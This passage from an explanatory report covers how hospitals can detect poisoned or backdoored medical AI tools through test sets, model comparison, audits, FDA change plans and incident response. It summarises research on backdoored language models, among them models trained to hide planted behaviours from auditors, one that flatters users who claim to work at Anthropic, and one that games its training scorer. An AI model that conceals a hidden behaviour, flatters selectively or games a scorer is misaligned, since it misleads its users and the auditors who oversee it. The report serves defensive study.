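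Privacy law complicates pooling data. Abtahi and colleagues explain that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, lets hospitals use records for their own operations, and for research under conditions such as an ethics board's approval or a data-use agreement. They argue that most hospitals still avoid large searches for anomalies in identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation also restricts some automated analysis of patient data. Abtahi and colleagues call these constraints "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers", which they present as their own reading, not legal advice.

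The pooled count above needs very little patient data. Each hospital could send the software version, the number of confirmed pneumonias in each group and the number the tool flagged, without names or films. Very small counts can still identify someone, so organisations that share statistics often leave them out. This could hide a backdoor, which is most likely to show up in small groups.

Counts also cover only the features that someone chose in advance to count. If one hospital suspects the side marker, the others have to search their archives for it and report new counts. The films can stay where they are, but each search needs staff and perhaps legal approval.

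The European Health Data Space, a system for linking health data across the EU's 27 member states, may make such searches easier. Abtahi and colleagues suggest using it to look for countries where a model behaves differently. They note that the European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the measures that put the system into operation.

### Rerunning the same cases after an update

Hospitals can check an update faster by running a fixed test set of saved cases with known answers through both the old and new versions. Because the cases are the same, any difference in the results comes from the software.

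For example, versions 4.2 and 4.3 of the triage tool might give the same result on 1,960 of 2,000 saved films. Only the old version is right on 30 of the other 40, and only the new one is right on the remaining ten. Accuracy has fallen by one percentage point, which could easily be chance if each version had been tested on different films. But if the two versions were equally good, each of the 40 films would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen only about 0.2% of the time. Staff can also check what the 30 films have in common.

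The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to install updates in a test environment first, check the model's performance there and keep a history of model versions with their training data and release dates. It also warns that updates can reset security settings to their defaults, so staff should rule out changed settings before they attribute a problem to the model's weights.

A fixed test set is most useful against poisoning if it includes rare cases as well as typical ones, such as films with odd markers and consultations with patients who take warfarin. The hospital should not share the set with the vendor, which might tune the product to it, even by accident. The wording of the note-writing assistant's drafts can vary between runs, so staff should run each saved consultation several times and count the dangerous mistakes. These tests will not detect a newly planted backdoor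 unless a saved case contains its trigger.

Comparing the old and new versions of a model on current patients can help detect a backdoor introduced by an update. For a few weeks after the update, the old version can score each new film in the background while staff use the new version. If a film contains the backdoor's trigger, the two scores will differ sharply, and staff can see this without knowing the diagnosis. The comparison requires extra computing power and an old version that is clean and still available.

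### Disagreement between models

MEDLEY, Abtahi and colleagues' proposal to compare several models, started as a way to deal with bias. In *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI*, Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2025) gave invented patient histories to more than 30 language models and showed the minority diagnoses alongside the common ones. They reasoned that a model trained in one region might recognise a disease that the others overlook. None of the experiments involved a poisoned model.

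Models disagreed a good deal even without tampering. Across 12 of the invented cases, the share of models that supported the consensus ranged from 48% to 95%. One more dissenting opinion about a patient is therefore almost no evidence of poisoning.

In the 2026 version of the proposal, Abtahi and colleagues would first measure how often the models normally disagree at a hospital, then watch for sudden increases in disagreement that affect one group of patients or one kind of decision. If one vendor's product departs from several others that still agree, that product is the suspect. If all the current products agree with one another but differ from older versions, a real change in medicine is more likely. None of this has been tested against poisoning.

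The number of alerts could be a serious problem. Abtahi and colleagues mention that expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. If two X-ray tools disagreed on 4% of 100,000 films a year, staff would have 4,000 disagreements to review. A backdoor whose trigger appeared on one film in 10,000 would add at most ten, and staff would not notice the rise from 4,000 to 4,010 unless someone sorted the cases by side marker.

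Comparing tools also works poorly if they share a base model or a public dataset, because they may then fail together. Counting shared errors gives some idea of how independent they are. If each tool misses 10% of 1,000 pneumonias, independent tools would miss about ten of the same films. An overlap of 60 would mean that they tend to fail together, though this might be only because faint pneumonias are hard to detect. Even a small overlap wouldn't rule out a shared backdoor, since ordinary films don't activate it. Bills of materials for both tools would be better evidence that they have no common parts.

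Some checks avoid the problem by not using a second trained model. A simple rule can block any draft note that recommends ibuprofen to a patient whose chart lists warfarin, and the knowledge-graph screen compares claims with stored facts. Abtahi and colleagues also favour products that produce intermediate results a person can check, such as Dynasmile, an orthodontic system that extracts 13 facial landmarks and eight smile measurements from video. An anatomically impossible result would stand out. Checks like these catch only the errors their designers thought of, but a poisoned base model can't disable them.

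### What auditors find with different kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case for giving auditors more access. It distinguishes black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs), white-box access (full access to the model, including the weights) and outside-the-box access (training data, documentation and the developer's own test results).

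| Access | What an auditor could learn about the missed pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | The score rises when the auditor removes the side marker from the film |
| Weights | The base model does not respond to the marker, so the fault probably entered during fine-tuning |
| Training data and records | One account changed 120 labels on films with that marker in one night |

Casper and colleagues describe audits that examine only a model's outputs as unreliable for finding backdoors. They argue that a model has too many possible inputs for outputs alone to give a general understanding of it, and that the results depend heavily on which inputs the auditor picks. A developer that knows the test cases can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who sees only outputs also can't tell a sound model from a faulty one whose bad outputs are filtered out.

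*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for testing outputs because this shows how the system would behave in practice, works for any kind of model and carries less risk than giving auditors stronger access. It treats access to outputs as the minimum for an informative audit. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues, who don't suggest leaving out output tests.

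Evidence is mixed on how much access to a model helps auditors. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal. It gave the answers it expected the scoring software used in training to favour, whatever the user needed. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three with access to its weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send prompts and read answers, did not. The result is encouraging for audits with full access, but the exercise can't show whether the weights or the data made the difference, and one unsuccessful team is a very small sample.

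Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 language models, then trained each model not to admit to it. An AI investigator questioned each model with various tools and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI model that wrote varied openings for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
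| Chat, plus a tool that altered internal activity to make the suspect more honest | 22.3% |

On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that read or altered internal activity raised average success from 40.2% with ordinary chat to 46.9%. On models with stronger training in concealment, the tools did slightly worse than chat. More access can't in itself make an auditor less able to find a fault, since the auditor can ignore the extra tools, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that noisy tools led the investigator to waste effort on false leads.

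One behaviour resembled a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the investigator made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. With this method, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor of the note-writing assistant would need the vendor's or provider's help to try this, because the finished product doesn't let customers send raw text to the model.

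Letting a model write freely doesn't always reveal a planted behaviour either. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, only one of 512 unprompted passages from a backdoored model related to its planted behaviour, which concerned Harry Potter. That passage stood out when the researchers compared the model's internal activity with that of a reference model.

Recent tests for backdoors in model weights have produced false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that wrongly flagged two of six clean models. The developers of those two had used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) only a quarter as large. Rescaling the measurements removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoored model in that experiment. An auditor who uses such a test should therefore ask the vendor how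 it trained the model. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner correctly identified three backdoored models but marked all five clean ones as "suspicious", so a hospital that rejected every suspicious model would have rejected all the clean ones too.

None of the 56 models in *AuditBench* was a medical product, and the investigator had no training data to search. In an audit of a medical vendor, the training data and change logs are probably worth asking for first, because auditors can use them to find a relabelling attack without guessing the trigger. Vendors may object that full access would expose their trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses on the vendor's computers without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement. They also recommend that every audit report state what access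 the auditor had, which would help a hospital judge how far to trust a clean report.

### The FDA's change plans

Makers of AI devices in the US can get approval for some future updates in advance by submitting a change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that the plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely effects. The agency reviews the plan with the device. The maker can then release updates that follow the plan without a new submission.

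If the X-ray vendor's plan allows retraining on new chest films, the vendor can release the next version once it passes the agreed tests. According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), a good plan includes separate test data, preset pass marks, real-world monitoring and criteria for rollback. The FDA says a change that falls outside the plan or doesn't follow the plan's testing method is a deviation and will probably need a new submission.

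A backdoored update could comply with the plan, because it would pass the same accuracy tests as a clean one. The plan helps against poisoning mainly by creating a record. The FDA recommends that labelling describe each change, the data behind it and the device's current performance, for example in a version history. If missed pneumonias increase in June, a hospital can check whether the vendor retrained the tool in May and on whose films. However, the recommendation isn't binding, and a short description of the data won't reveal false labels.

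The FDA has not settled how to monitor devices built on generative AI. It published a discussion paper on them on August 18 (FDA, 2026), with comments due by October 19. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that monitoring may need to cover the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) says the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. This exchange might be reasonable for common errors, which monitoring finds quickly, but it would be a poor one for backdoors, because a single hospital might take years to see enough affected patients to detect one.

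### Responding to a suspected problem

A hospital can protect patients from a failure without knowing its cause. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends preparing several levels of response, from limiting use of the product to shutting it down, each with a plan for continuing care. If only films with an unusual marker look suspect, staff can send those to a radiologist and keep using the tool to sort the rest. If they can't tell which films are affected, they should switch the tool off.

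If a hospital turns off the X-ray tool, someone has to decide the reading order. A written fallback might put films from the emergency department and intensive care first and the rest in order of arrival, with an extra radiologist on call. Doctors can type or dictate their notes without the assistant, but they will need more time for each patient. The Council advises hospitals to rehearse such incidents with their vendors. Hospitals can also use these rehearsals to check whether staff still know how to work without these tools.

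Staff should preserve evidence before they restore an old version, because restoring it may overwrite an altered file.

| Evidence | X-ray tool | Note-writing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What went in | The original film with its markers and file data | The recording, transcript, chart extracts and guideline passages |
| What came out | The score, place in the queue and time of reading | The draft, the doctor's edits and the signed note |
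| What was running | The weights file, its fingerprint and the settings | The model name, configuration code and vendor's instructions |
| What others hold | The vendor's label log and release history | The vendor's and provider's records of the request |

The hospital should ask the vendor to save its records on the first day, since companies routinely delete old logs.

The US medical device reporting rule, 21 CFR Part 803, also requires a hospital to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days about a death that a device may have caused or contributed to. The hospital must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device. It doesn't have to prove that the tool was at fault, let alone that someone poisoned it. The rule would cover the X-ray tool, but usually not the note-writing assistant.

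An old version of a model may no longer be safe to bring back. If the hospital has bought a new X-ray detector since it last used version 4.2, that version may perform badly on the new images. The Council recommends a shortened validation in the current setting before staff rely on it again.

Switching the tool off also does not help earlier patients. Staff should find past films that share the suspicious feature and check whether a late reading changed anyone's treatment. For the note-writing assistant, they should search signed notes for the same dangerous advice, correct the charts and contact the patients who received it.

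### Telling poisoning from drift

The FDA attributes drift to changes in patients, clinical practice, data and healthcare infrastructure, among other things. A hospital can distinguish some of these from a change in the product by rerunning the model on films taken before the problem began. If those films now get different scores, the weights, settings or software have changed. If the scores are the same, the model probably hasn't changed and the new films differ in some way.

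A backdoor can look like drift even in this test. Suppose the hospital replaces its side markers in March, and the new style happens to be the trigger that an attacker planted two years earlier. Missed pneumonias rise, the saved films still get their old scores, and the obvious explanation is that the tool handles the new markers badly. Digitally swapping the markers would confirm that explanation but wouldn't show whether anyone had planned the weakness.

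Finding out where the weakness came from requires evidence from several organisations.

| Who investigates | What they could establish | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | The failure is real and depends on the marker | It has no training records |
| The vendor | Which version introduced the fault, and who changed the labels | Incomplete logs, or a reason not to look |
| The upstream supplier | Whether its own data or weights changed | It may have deleted them, and may owe nobody an answer |
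| A regulator or the police | Who used the account that changed the labels | Legal powers can't recover records that nobody kept |

Abtahi and colleagues point out that vendors have legal and reputational reasons to deny or conceal a compromise, and that tracing a fault to a supplier takes more coordination between hospitals than current arrangements support. An independent auditor with access to the vendor's records would help with the first problem. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that when a device is built on another company's generative model, limited information about that model makes it hard to attribute an error to the device itself.

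If the fault came from the web photographs that the university group deleted, it may never be possible to find out how it got there. The hospital still has to decide whether to use the tool again, and could reasonably do so if the vendor rebuilds it on a base model with better records, retrains it with the markers blanked out, and shows that changing the marker no longer affects the score.
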